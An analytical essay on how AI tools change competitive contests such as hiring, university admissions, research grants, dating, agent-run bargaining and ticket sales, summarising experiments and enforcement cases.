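Shahidi and colleagues cite the spelling trial as evidence that AI can substantially improve people's chances of being hired. The trial supports this for one person in a market where many others don't have the tool. But the people with help may have taken jobs from the people without, so the trial can't show what happens when everyone has it.

Suppose 20,000 people apply for work, half of them with the tool's help, and 1,000 would have found jobs without it. The trial would show the same 8 percent gain in two very different situations.

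| | Hired without help | Hired with help | Total | Total if everyone has help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of jobs is fixed | 481 | 519 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clearer résumés lead employers to fill more jobs | 500 | 540 | 1,040 | 1,080 |

In the first row, 19 of the people hired with help took jobs that would otherwise have gone to 19 people in the other group. Giving everybody the tool would cancel the gain. In the second row nobody loses, and giving everybody the tool would double the gain.

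Van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't measure this displacement. They expect it to be small, and perhaps welcome, because people who had just joined the platform were competing with established workers. To measure it, researchers would need to run the trial in many separate markets, offer the tool to a different share of applicants in each, and check whether those without it do worse where more of their rivals have it.

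Cui and colleagues' comparison has the same limit. Workers with access to the AI button were 5 percent more likely to get a callback, but this estimate doesn't hold under stricter checks, and total hiring on the platform didn't change. If the gain was real, the extra callbacks probably would have otherwise gone to other applicants.

The spelling trial found that employers weren't disappointed in hires who had used the tool. This finding is easier to interpret because it is about each hire individually and doesn't depend on whether those people displaced someone else. The number of applications is also easier to interpret, because it is measured before applicants compete for jobs. People with help didn't send more applications than the others, which at least counts against the idea that any AI tool makes people apply for everything. But the tool only checked spelling and grammar, and an agent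 that fills in and submits forms could have quite a different effect.

### When employers can advertise for nothing

Employers' use of AI can also waste applicants' time. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes a large experiment on an online job platform in which randomly chosen employers could start from a job advertisement drafted by AI. Those employers spent 44 percent less time writing and were 19 percent more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires. The extra advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI drafts were vaguer.

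Writing a job advertisement used to take some effort, so posting one suggested that the employer seriously wanted to hire. Suppose 100 employers would normally post 50 jobs and fill 20 of them. With AI they post about 60 and still fill 20. If each posting attracts 30 people, the 10 extra postings lead applicants to write about 300 more applications to employers who will hire nobody.

This trial does provide some evidence about the market, since the extra posts came with no extra matches and the harm fell on people outside the treated group. But it covers new advertisements on one platform, and provides little evidence about companies that advertise through a personnel department. Unserious advertisements are common elsewhere, too. Walker cites Greenhouse data in which 18 to 22 percent of advertisements in a typical quarter are for jobs the company isn't actively trying to fill.

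### Interviews by AI

If employers can't learn much from letters, they can interview more people, and AI makes this affordable. According to Greenhouse, which sells interview software, 63 percent of American job seekers have been interviewed by an AI system. Walker adds that 38 percent say they have abandoned an application because it required such an interview.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether such interviews work. It reports a trial with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants had a telephone-style interview with a human recruiter, some were interviewed by an AI voice, and some could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Afterwards everyone took a language and reasoning test, and human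 recruiters decided whom to hire.

Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 percent got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by a person. The company's own recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still be in the job a month later. Transcripts suggest that the AI covered the required topics more consistently and got more relevant information out of people. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the workers hired this way were no less productive.

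Most applicants didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who could choose, 78 percent chose the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who chose a person. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 6 percent to 3.3 percent. But 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7 percent had technical trouble.

Three features of the trial limit what it shows about positional contests. Recruiters offered a job to anyone who was good enough, rather than ranking people for a fixed number of places, so one person's offer didn't necessarily prevent someone else from getting one. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the trial covers one company, one country and one type of job. And the applicants weren't using their own agents to answer the questions. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory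 post at the company after the study ended.

The AI interviews didn't save as much work as it might seem. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. They also relied more on the language test and less on the interview when the AI had conducted it.

*Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which employers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Recruiters who saw the AI's reports chose candidates with weaker résumés but better interview results than those chosen by recruiters who saw only the résumés. This suggests that the interviews contain information that résumés don't, but it doesn't prove that the recruiters with reports chose better workers, because the same AI wrote the reports and judged the candidates'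 skills.

Part of that information is who turned up. Three-quarters of the applicants didn't, and people who will spend half an hour on an interview are probably more interested in the job than those whose software applied for it. So an AI interview may work as a signal of interest because it takes applicants' time, even though it costs the employer very little. That will last only as long as applicants have to do the talking themselves. Shahidi and colleagues list job interviews among the tasks agents could perform entirely on their users' behalf, and if that becomes common, employers will learn no more from the interview than from the letter.

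### In-person tests and AI screeners

A supervised test in the employer's office is harder to hand over to an agent, so it would again distinguish people who can do the work from people who can't. None of these experiments tried it, so the case for it rests on theory and on evidence that employers want something more reliable than text. It would also bring back much of the effort that AI saved. If a firm tests 20 people for two hours each to fill one job, they spend 40 hours in total and 19 of them are not hired. Testing all 200 applicants would take 400 hours, so the firm would need some way to choose the 20, and it might have to use the letters it no longer trusts.

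Galdin and Silbert suggest another answer, which is to hire more people for short trial periods and judge them by their work. This suits a website where jobs take a few days, but it is harder to ask someone to leave a permanent job for a two-week trial.

Many firms instead use AI to read the applications, but *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models consistently prefer résumés they wrote themselves to equivalent ones written by people. The preference remains after accounting for content quality and is stronger in larger models.

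An applicant would then gain by finding out which model the employer uses and having the same one write the résumé. An agent could do this for hundreds of employers, while someone who writes their own résumé would lose out for a reason unrelated to the job. As with the text that some applicants hide in their applications, the advantage would disappear once everybody did it, so the race for the right model is almost entirely wasteful. The employer starts this race by choosing the screener. This part of the "doom loop" that Chait describes is easier to stop than most, because an employer could test its screener for this bias before using it.

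### Which of the three harms has the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for the first step towards worse selection, the loss of information in written applications. Galdin and Silbert and Cui and colleagues found it using different measures of tailoring, though on the same platform, and Cowgill and colleagues found it in experiments where they knew the right answers. The evidence that employers then hire worse people is much weaker. It comes mainly from a simulation, and the number of jobs that workers finished has hardly changed. Employers may be replacing the lost information with reputations, tests and interviews, or they may not yet have noticed the loss. Completion is also an undemanding measure for small coding jobs, so it could miss a decline in quality.

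There is good evidence that employers and applicants have shifted work onto each other. Employers receive more applications, and on Freelancer.com they looked at more of them for each job they filled. AI's share of the increase is uncertain, because nobody has separated its effect from that of a weak job market. The clearest causal evidence comes from Wiles and Horton's experiment, in which employers' AI-written job ads wasted applicants' time, the reverse of what recruiters complain about.

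The escalation argument centres on wasted effort by applicants, the harm with the least evidence. On Freelancer.com, the rough total time applicants spent per job rose from 42 to 68 minutes. This fits the argument, but more applicants per job could explain most of the rise. The platform also restricts bidding, and its data stop in July 2024, before agents that apply on their own became widely available. Outside such platforms, almost nobody records how long applicants spend on applications, including those that get no reply, so recruiting companies' published figures could miss a large increase in wasted time.

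## University places, research grants and dating

On Freelancer.com, lower bids partly made up for the information employers lost when proposals stopped revealing which workers were able. Selective universities and research funders can't adjust that way, because they have a set number of places or a set budget and don't choose whoever asks for the least. This makes their contests closer to a pure competition for rank than most hiring. Dating has no price either, but people want different partners, so one person's gain is less often another's loss.

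### Admissions essays

University places are scarce only at some universities, and a student who takes a place at a college with room to spare does not displace anyone. Common App's *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (2026) counts 10.8 million applications, 6 percent more than a year earlier, through the shared form that 1,146 colleges accept. But 41.3 percent of those colleges received fewer applications than the year before, according to the website The College Investor.

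The average applicant applied to 7.06 colleges, up from 6.79 a year earlier and 4.73 a decade ago. The latest rise of 0.27 is only slightly larger than the decade's yearly average of about 0.23, so there is no sign of a sudden surge like the one on Freelancer.com. AI has mainly made the essays easier to write, but college applications usually also involve transcripts and recommendation letters, which applicants can't produce in a minute.

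In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays, and from 2023 had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. It flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT's release, which suggests it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56 percent of applicants (69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones).

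The essays got better after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance, such as evidence of leadership. But the programme admitted AI users less often. In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflects who used AI, because it shrinks to 1.5 points when Isley and colleagues compare applicants with similar grades, test scores, recommendations and hundreds of other characteristics. AI users submitted 2.3 flagged essays on average, so AI lowered their chance of admission by about 3.5 points in total. Among applicants whose essays were equally good, the reduction was about 6 points, because better writing had offset part of the penalty. Differences that the application files don't record could still explain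 part of these reductions.

The admissions office didn't use detection software, so its readers must have noticed for themselves. To test whether they could, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would pick out the AI-written one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers allowed for quality. But the detector classed about a third of those suspected essays as not AI-written. Applicants who write their own essays can therefore lose marks because other people use AI, which is another positional externality.

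In the two-candidate contest for $100, buying an agent paid off whatever the rival did. In this programme, applicants who let AI write their essays did worse on average, yet more applicants did this every year. They may not have known about the penalty, or may have cared more about saving time. The penalty can discourage escalation only while readers recognise AI writing and object to it. A programme that allows AI might not penalise it at all.

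### Whether AI makes admissions fairer

Rich families have long paid consultants to help with application essays, so a free writing assistant could make admissions more equal. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) examined 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024 and estimated how much of each essay resembled AI writing. In 2024 the average was 10 percent for lower-income applicants, defined as those who qualified for a fee waiver, and 8 percent for the others.

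Lower-income applicants used AI more but seem to have got less out of it. Lee and colleagues compared people with similar grades and test scores. When an essay was 13 percent AI-like, the odds of admission were 22 percent lower than with no AI use for lower-income applicants, and 11 percent lower for everyone else. At each group's average admission rate, that would reduce a lower-income applicant's chance of admission by about a fifth, from 12.3 percent to about 10, and a richer applicant's by about a twelfth, from 26.3 percent to about 24, though the drop in percentage points is roughly the same.

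Essay length explains up to a quarter of the difference, since lower-income AI users wrote shorter essays. The rest may come from how admissions readers judge the essays. Lee and colleagues cite research in which readers distrusted very polished essays that didn't fit the rest of the application, and a fluent essay may look more out of place in an application from a struggling school.

The gap in admission rates between the two groups also grew, from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14 in 2024. This is only weak evidence that AI widened the gap, which had already started to change in 2022, probably when universities changed their test requirements during the pandemic.

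### What universities lose when essays converge

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT came out. The later ones used more varied words but contained more similar ideas, both within each essay and from one applicant to the next. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, even when considering many together, because the varied wording impressed them. So readers may admire a common idea because its wording is fresh. They may also wrongly suspect a student of using AI when she wrote every word herself.

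If AI makes application essays less informative, how much a university loses depends on how informative they were before. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of thousands of essays written without AI differed from 120 AI-written essays on the same question. Applicants whose essays were least like the AI ones had higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and later earned higher college grades.

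The link with grades is very weak, though. Essays one standard deviation further from AI writing went with grades only 0.05 standard deviations higher. If the standard deviation of students' grades is 0.4 on a four-point scale, that is 0.02 of a point. A university that lost this information would predict grades almost as well as before, especially since it also sees applicants' school grades. Essays may be more useful for judging things that grades don't measure, such as motivation or commitment to public service. These studies also don't track how applicants who used AI did in their degrees, so they can't show whether universities now choose worse students.

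Duke University stopped giving application essays a numerical score in 2024, though it still reads them. Its dean of undergraduate admissions, Christoph Guttentag, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that generative AI and paid consultants were the reason. A numerical score rewards every small improvement, so dropping it probably gives applicants less reason to keep polishing their essays.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, by contrast, used AI to assess the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Fortune (2025) reported that many applicants and parents objected. Another, practical objection is that scores for grammar and style now depend heavily on whether the applicant used AI, since these are among the qualities that AI improved most in Isley and colleagues' data.

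In Britain, the national admissions service, UCAS, replaced its long personal statement with three separate questions for students starting in 2026. UCAS says the change will make applications clearer, fairer and easier to compare, and doesn't include AI among those reasons. Short answers to set questions may be harder to pad, but they aren't harder for AI to write. Interviews and supervised essays would be harder to do with AI, but they would take as much time as the in-person tests employers could use. The master's programme also overhauled its admissions process after seeing Isley and colleagues' results.

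### The surge in grant applications

Funders set their budgets in advance, so when one researcher wins a grant, another nearly always misses out. The European Research Council (ERC) spends nearly €3 billion a year on basic research, and its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. The figures for its last two calls come from UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026), Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) and Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026).

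| ERC Starting Grants | 2026 call | 2027 call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 4,807 | 7,710 |
| Budget | €705 million | €594 million |
| Grants | 421 | up to 373 |
| Success rate | 8.8% | about 4.8% (projected) |
| Years since PhD | 2 to 7 | 0 to 10 |

The smaller budget explains little of the fall in the success rate. If the number of grants had stayed at 421, the rate would still have dropped to 5.5 percent. If the number of grants had fallen to 373 but proposals had not increased, the rate would have dropped only to 7.8 percent.

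The new eligibility rule could explain the whole rise in proposals. It covers ten years' worth of PhDs instead of five, so the number would double without anybody using AI if researchers from every year applied at the same rate, though people who have just finished a PhD probably apply less often. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, says that language models help applicants write and format proposals much faster, so AI may well have contributed. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications had already risen by 13 and then 22 percent in the two calls before the rule changed.

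Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, fit the AI explanation less well. Applications rose by 37 percent between 2024 and 2026, but nearly all of the increase came in 2025. In 2026 they grew by only 3.9 percent, according to the ERC (2026), although AI tools had improved a great deal in the meantime. Most applicants may already have been using AI by 2025, or something else may have caused that year's jump.

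Applications to other funders have also risen. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which pay for postdoctoral research, received over 17,000 applications in 2025, nearly 65 percent more than in 2024. Nature (2025) expected the success rate to fall from nearly 17 percent to below 10 percent. In Germany, applications for the main research funder's early-career grants and the Humboldt Foundation's postdoctoral fellowships rose by about 20 percent, according to a news report by Naddaf (2025). Applicants from India and China accounted for the largest share of the Humboldt increase.

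Rejections also lead to more applications. Going by the Marie Skłodowska-Curie figures, roughly 8,500 people failed to win a fellowship in 2024 and more than 15,000 in 2025. Many of them still need a research post, and the ERC now accepts proposals from people who have only just finished a PhD. A shortage of money can therefore increase applications even without AI, and AI makes it easier for rejected applicants to try again.

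Whether applicants waste more time than before depends on how much time AI saves them on each proposal. If a Starting Grant proposal takes 20 working days, applicants spent about 230 days of work for each grant awarded in the 2026 call and about 410 in the 2027 call. AI would have to cut the time per proposal to 11 days to keep that total from rising. Some of the work is useful whoever wins, since planning a project can improve it and a rejected researcher can send the plan to another funder.

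### Who reads the proposals

The ERC has 91 panels of academics who shortlist proposals, examine them in depth and then interview the applicants. A panel normally handles 50 to 150 proposals, but some have recently had more than 250. After the surge in 2025, reviewers told the news service Science|Business that they felt the strain but could still cope. Some funders, including the US National Institutes of Health, have limited how many proposals a researcher may submit.

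Reviewers may also find it harder to tell proposals apart. The preprint *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5 percent of proposals in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie competition now score below the quality threshold of 70 percent, compared with about 20 percent in earlier years. At that rate, around 16,000 of 17,000 applications would pass and compete for about 1,650 fellowships. When so many proposals have similar scores, an applicant can easily miss out on a fellowship because one reviewer marked the proposal two points too low.

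The preprint links this bunching to the rapid spread of language models, which is plausible if AI removes the flaws that used to get weak proposals rejected. But the evidence is mainly that the two happened at the same time. Stronger researchers may instead be applying because they have fewer options elsewhere, or reviewers may be marking more generously. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) notes that some funders already draw lots among proposals that are too close to rank.

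The ERC has some protection against this because it interviews shortlisted applicants, and researchers who let AI do their thinking would have trouble defending their projects in person. But interviews don't help with the first cut, which panels make from written applications.

### Polishing papers that nobody reads

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models a journal in which both authors and reviewers can use AI. Authors decide how much to polish their papers, and polishing makes a paper look better without improving the research. The editor invites reviewers and accepts a fixed share of the papers, choosing those with the best reports.

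A reviewer can decline the invitation, read the paper properly, or send in an AI-written report without reading the paper. Suppose that the deadlines and administration that come with accepting are a burden of 4 points, and that a good report earns 10 points of reputation. Reading the paper takes between 0 and 12 points of effort, depending on how conscientious the reviewer is. Reviewers who would spend less than 6 points on reading come out ahead, so they accept and read the paper. The others decline. If reading effort is spread evenly across that range, half of those invited accept, and all of them read the paper.

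An AI-written report earns part of the 10 points, depending on how convincing it looks. If it is less than 40 percent as convincing as a real one, it earns less than the 4 points a reviewer loses by accepting, so nobody submits one. At 40 percent, reviewers who used to decline can accept and submit an AI report without losing points. The editor then finds twice as many willing reviewers, but only half of the reports are real. At 70 percent, an AI report leaves a reviewer 3 points ahead, so everyone who would lose more than 3 points by reading the paper stops reading, and only a quarter of the reports are real.

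Polish can impress only reviewers who read the paper. In the model, authors keep polishing until a little more of it costs as much as it gains them, which happens when

extra cost of polishing = V × β × m × h.

V is the value of getting published, β is how much polish sways a reader, m is the share of reviewers who read, and h measures how many papers are close to the cutoff, where a slightly better report would change the decision. If m falls from 1 to a half and the rest stays about the same, an author gains about half as much from polishing, so everyone does less of it.

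In the model, all authors polish equally, so their chances of acceptance don't change, and they are better off because they waste less effort. The editor is worse off because less informative reports make selection worse. Both effects also occur when Spence's signals stop working.

Hakobyan's advice to editors therefore changes once AI reports become common. While reviewers still read the papers, a journal should accept fewer of them, which improves selection and reduces polishing. After that, stricter acceptance makes authors polish more without improving selection, so the editor should try to detect AI reports instead. For example, if two of four reports are real and the editor catches one of the fakes, two of the remaining three are real. But more informative reviewing also gives authors a reason to polish again. Hakobyan requires that the reform leave authors no worse off, so the editor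 has to make up for the extra polishing by accepting more papers.

This is a theory, and much depends on how careless reviewers behave. The model assumes that AI reports contain no information, but a real one could be useful if it caught a mistake in a proof. The model also assumes that reviewers who don't read are unaffected by polish. A panel member with 250 proposals is more likely to skim them than to leave them unread, and polish may help a skimmed proposal. Hasty reading would then make polishing more worthwhile. Admissions officers seem to behave differently again, since they marked down essays they suspected were AI-written. More careful reading there could make using AI less worthwhile.

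### Dating and AI clones

Dating is zero-sum only to the extent that people want the same partners. Tastes differ, so someone who loves hiking and someone who loves opera can both find better partners without competing with each other. The number of couples isn't fixed either, because people who meet nobody suitable may stay single. Agents that search well could therefore do more good in dating than in a competition for grants.

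However, the agents would have to know their users well. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which each person has an "AI clone", an imperfect copy that can be compared with an unlimited number of other clones. Liang shows that when enough traits matter, even slightly inaccurate clones lead to worse matches than meeting two people in person.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two people's mismatch score is the sum of the squared differences between them on each trait, so a lower score means a better fit. Two strangers score 2 on average, however many traits there are. Each clone gets every trait wrong by a random amount, typically about 0.3, on a scale where people score 1 on average when compared with someone exactly average on every trait. The platform pairs people whose clones match perfectly.

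| Traits that matter | Perfect match between clones | Better of two people met in person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

With ten traits, the clones find a much better partner. As the number of traits grows, people differ less on each one, but the clone's error on each stays the same size. By 1,000 traits the errors are much larger than the real differences, so two people with identical clones are hardly better suited than strangers. The benefit of meeting two people and choosing the better one also shrinks as traits are added, but more slowly, because people see each other without error.

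The clones lose only because they make a new error of the same size on every trait. If an agent had learned enough from years of conversation that its errors shrank in proportion to the size of the trait, the clones would stay ahead however many traits mattered. People could also use both methods, with an agent picking ten people out of thousands to meet and its user making the final choice.

### What AI-written messages may do to dating

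There is much less evidence about dating than about hiring or admissions. Galdin and Silbert measured the effect of AI-written job proposals, but no study seems to have done the same for dating messages, although dating companies have records of who wrote to whom and who replied. Anecdotes about agents that flirt for their users show that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the users end up with better partners.

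The hiring research suggests that AI would make first messages on dating apps less useful for deciding whom to answer. A good first message shows that the sender has read the other person's profile, much as a tailored proposal showed that a worker had read the job advertisement. Suppose a woman receives 20 messages a week and five of them are thoughtful. If AI writes every message and each man contacts three times as many women, she will receive 60, all of which seem thoughtful. The men are no more likely to find a partner than before, while she has three times as much to read and no good way to choose. She may fall back on photographs or stop replying. Some dating apps already limit how many people a user can contact, which would reduce her reading but wouldn't show her who had written their own message.

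In dating, unlike in hiring, a lower price can't make up for a poor match. If two poorly matched people meet because their agents wrote charming messages, they will probably realize it within an hour, but both will have lost an evening.

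## Bargaining, bidding and the competition for attention

Contests over price are mostly transfers. A buyer who overpays by $10 loses money that the seller gains, whereas two badly matched people who spend an evening together both lose the evening. Price contests therefore usually waste less than contests for jobs or grants, where much of the losers' work is of no use to anyone.

In the earlier bicycle example, the seller would accept $40 and the buyer would pay up to $60, so haggling only settles how they split a $20 gain. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes the same thing in simulated markets where AI agents set the prices. When firms sold identical products, higher prices moved more of the gain from customers to firms without changing the total. When the products differed, high prices also made the total gain 13 to 15 percent smaller than under ordinary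 competition.

The $20 gain from the bicycle sale can shrink too. If the agents fail to agree, the buyer and seller lose all of it. If they take a month to agree, the buyer spends that month without a bicycle, and every extra round of offers uses some computing power. Each side may also pay for a better agent, as in the contest for $100. If a better agent costs $3 and wins its user another $5 only while the other side has an ordinary one, both sides buy one and keep $7 each instead of $10. This waste is limited because neither side would pay more for an agent than the $20 at stake.

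### Whether the losers noticed

People have little reason to pay for a better agent unless they know that theirs is losing. In Project Deal, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, most of whom didn't seem to know when their agent was losing.

Anthropic found 44 items that sold through the stronger model, Opus, in one of the two mixed markets and through the weaker model, Haiku, in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus, after buyers bid up the price, and for $35 through Haiku, which had asked for $40. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though these averages cover different items.

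Afterwards, participants looked at the results of all four markets without knowing which model had acted for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

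People who can't tell that they are losing won't pay to upgrade, so they waste less money, but the transfer from them to people with better agents continues. Companies that sell better agents will presumably point out the difference, and 46 percent of the participants said they would pay for a service like this one.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set.

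Anthropic was studying its own models and benefits if people believe that its more expensive one gets better deals. Its researchers also note that Opus may have found better trades to make, which would exaggerate its effect on prices. Everyone had Opus in the only binding market, where the deals came to just over $4,000, so nobody lost money to a stronger model.

### Weak agents and slow deals

Stronger agents also got better prices in tests with other companies' models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals between two strong agents, a weaker buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more, and a weaker seller received 7 to 14 percent less. On a $30,000 car, that would cost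 the buyer $300 to $600 and the seller $2,100 to $4,200.

Some agents made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases. Several agents told the seller their budget when asked, and the seller then raised the price towards it, sometimes above the listed price. Agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, so richer users might overpay. Some agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the experiment cut them off after 30 rounds.

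Models have improved a lot since then, and newer tests show which of these problems went away. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts in which the buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller didn't. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Almost 99 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, so the worst kind of waste, failing to agree at all, was rare.

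But the agents were slow, taking about three rounds on average when perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each round of delay cut a deal's value by 10 percent, for example, a deal in the third round would be worth 81 percent of one in the first. Liang and Xu estimate that delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain, depending on how much value they assumed each round removed. They treat this as a stress test. The real loss is probably much smaller when software can finish three rounds in a minute, but it could be large if a manager had to approve every offer. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and still created more value before subtracting the loss from delay.

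Instructions mattered more in Liang and Xu's experiments than in Project Deal. They told each agent how much its side would lose from delay, and this number explained 90 percent of the variation in how the two sides shared the gain. Users can set the number to anything, whatever they would really lose, so everyone is tempted to pretend to be patient, although the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A race to appear patient would cost almost no money, but it could bring back the failed deals that Hadfield and Koh worry about.

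Paying for a more capable model doesn't guarantee a larger share of the gain. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent when selling to other companies' models, less than any other top model. Google's best model got 67 percent when buying from other companies' models. Within one company's range, the stronger model usually did better, but across companies, differences in bargaining style could matter more than ability.

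*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found another kind of waste, in which agents miss trades that would benefit both sides. Two agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, down payment and warranty. A buyer who needs the car quickly and a seller who wants a large down payment can both gain by trading faster delivery for a larger down payment. The researchers told some agents what mattered most to the other side. The agents noted this correctly in their reasoning, but when they conceded on those terms, they didn't reliably gain on the terms that mattered most to their own side. When only the seller's agent had the information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

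The first price either agent named influenced the result much more than the two users' priorities did. Requiring agents to plan an exchange before each offer didn't produce better deals. The main tests used one open model, and a repeat used another. Both were already behind the best commercial models, which may have learned to make such exchanges.

Most of these experiments put one buyer against one seller, whereas a positional contest has rivals on the same side. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained only in one-to-one negotiations made far fewer deals when rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model trained specifically to handle several buyers at once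 beat larger general-purpose models. If that result holds up, people who want an edge will pay for specialised agents, and their rivals will have to buy them too.

Some people may not want an agent to bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants liked an AI adviser best but earned the most when an agent acted for them. They earned less with the adviser because they changed or ignored much of its advice.

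### Tickets and the race to be first

If a seller fixes the price and has fewer items than buyers want, something other than price has to determine who gets them, and online that is often speed. Concert tickets are the best-known case, and restaurant tables and limited releases of trainers work in much the same way.

Suppose a venue sells 100 tickets at $50 each, and 1,000 fans value a ticket at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $200. At $50, 750 of them want one. The 100 keenest would pay $180 or more, so anyone who gets a ticket for $50 can resell it for about $180. That gain of $130 a ticket, or $13,000 for the whole concert, goes to whoever buys first. By Tullock's formula, four equally matched ticket brokers would spend a total of $9,750 on software, extra accounts and staff to win it.

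Suppose the venue instead asks for sealed bids by Friday. The 100 highest bidders each get a ticket, and all of them pay the highest losing bid, which is about $180. Bidding early brings no advantage. A fan's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can do no better than to bid what the ticket is worth to her. The most expensive agent therefore has no advantage over one that can only submit a number.

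The same 100 fans attend in both cases and pay about $180 each. The auction gives the $13,000 to the artist and the venue, while under the fixed price the brokers get it and use up three-quarters of it in the race. The saving depends partly on the payment rule. If winners paid their own bids, each fan would want to bid just above the highest losing bid, and an agent good at guessing other people's bids would again be worth buying.

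Artists often keep prices low so that people who can't afford $180 can come. An auction would defeat that aim, as brokers do. Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, estimates that brokers and ticketing platforms' fees add more than $11 billion a year to what Americans pay, and wants regulators to treat resale above the original price as an unfair practice. That sum is mostly a transfer, and the estimate doesn't show how much of it brokers waste.

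A ban on profitable resale would remove the brokers' $130, but 750 fans would still be competing for $50 tickets worth an average of $125 to them. If each fan has a personal agent, all 750 can apply in the first second.

### What the laws against ticket bots achieved

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, against three brokers it said had bought more than 150,000 tickets. The judgments came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket.

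The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, only the second time in nearly a decade that it had enforced the law, according to the National Consumers League. The case was against Key Investment Group, which bought at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months for nearly $57 million, as AJC's *FTC sues ticket reseller saying it illegally exceeded purchase limits* (2025) reports. Another broker, Elite Events, used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets for one Metallica concert. Its penalty was $10.7 million, but all except $300,000 was suspended, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*. That case covered 2,400 events, so the unsuspended penalty came to $125 per event.

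A much larger case followed in October 2026. The government accuses the broker REPS & Company of using thousands of accounts to buy more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them, according to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). If the $120 million is profit, that is less than $7 a ticket, so many tickets probably sold for little more than they cost.

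These cases show that brokers kept buying in bulk while the law was in force, and that those who settled paid little. They can't show how much worse things would have been without the law, because nobody can count the brokers it deterred.

The cases also show that the race didn't depend on bots. According to the FTC, Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, who used false names, thousands of virtual credit card numbers and software that disguised their location. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* reports that in April 2026 a judge in Maryland let the case against Key Investment Group go ahead because the law isn't limited to bots. A constitutional challenge to the case was still pending in May.

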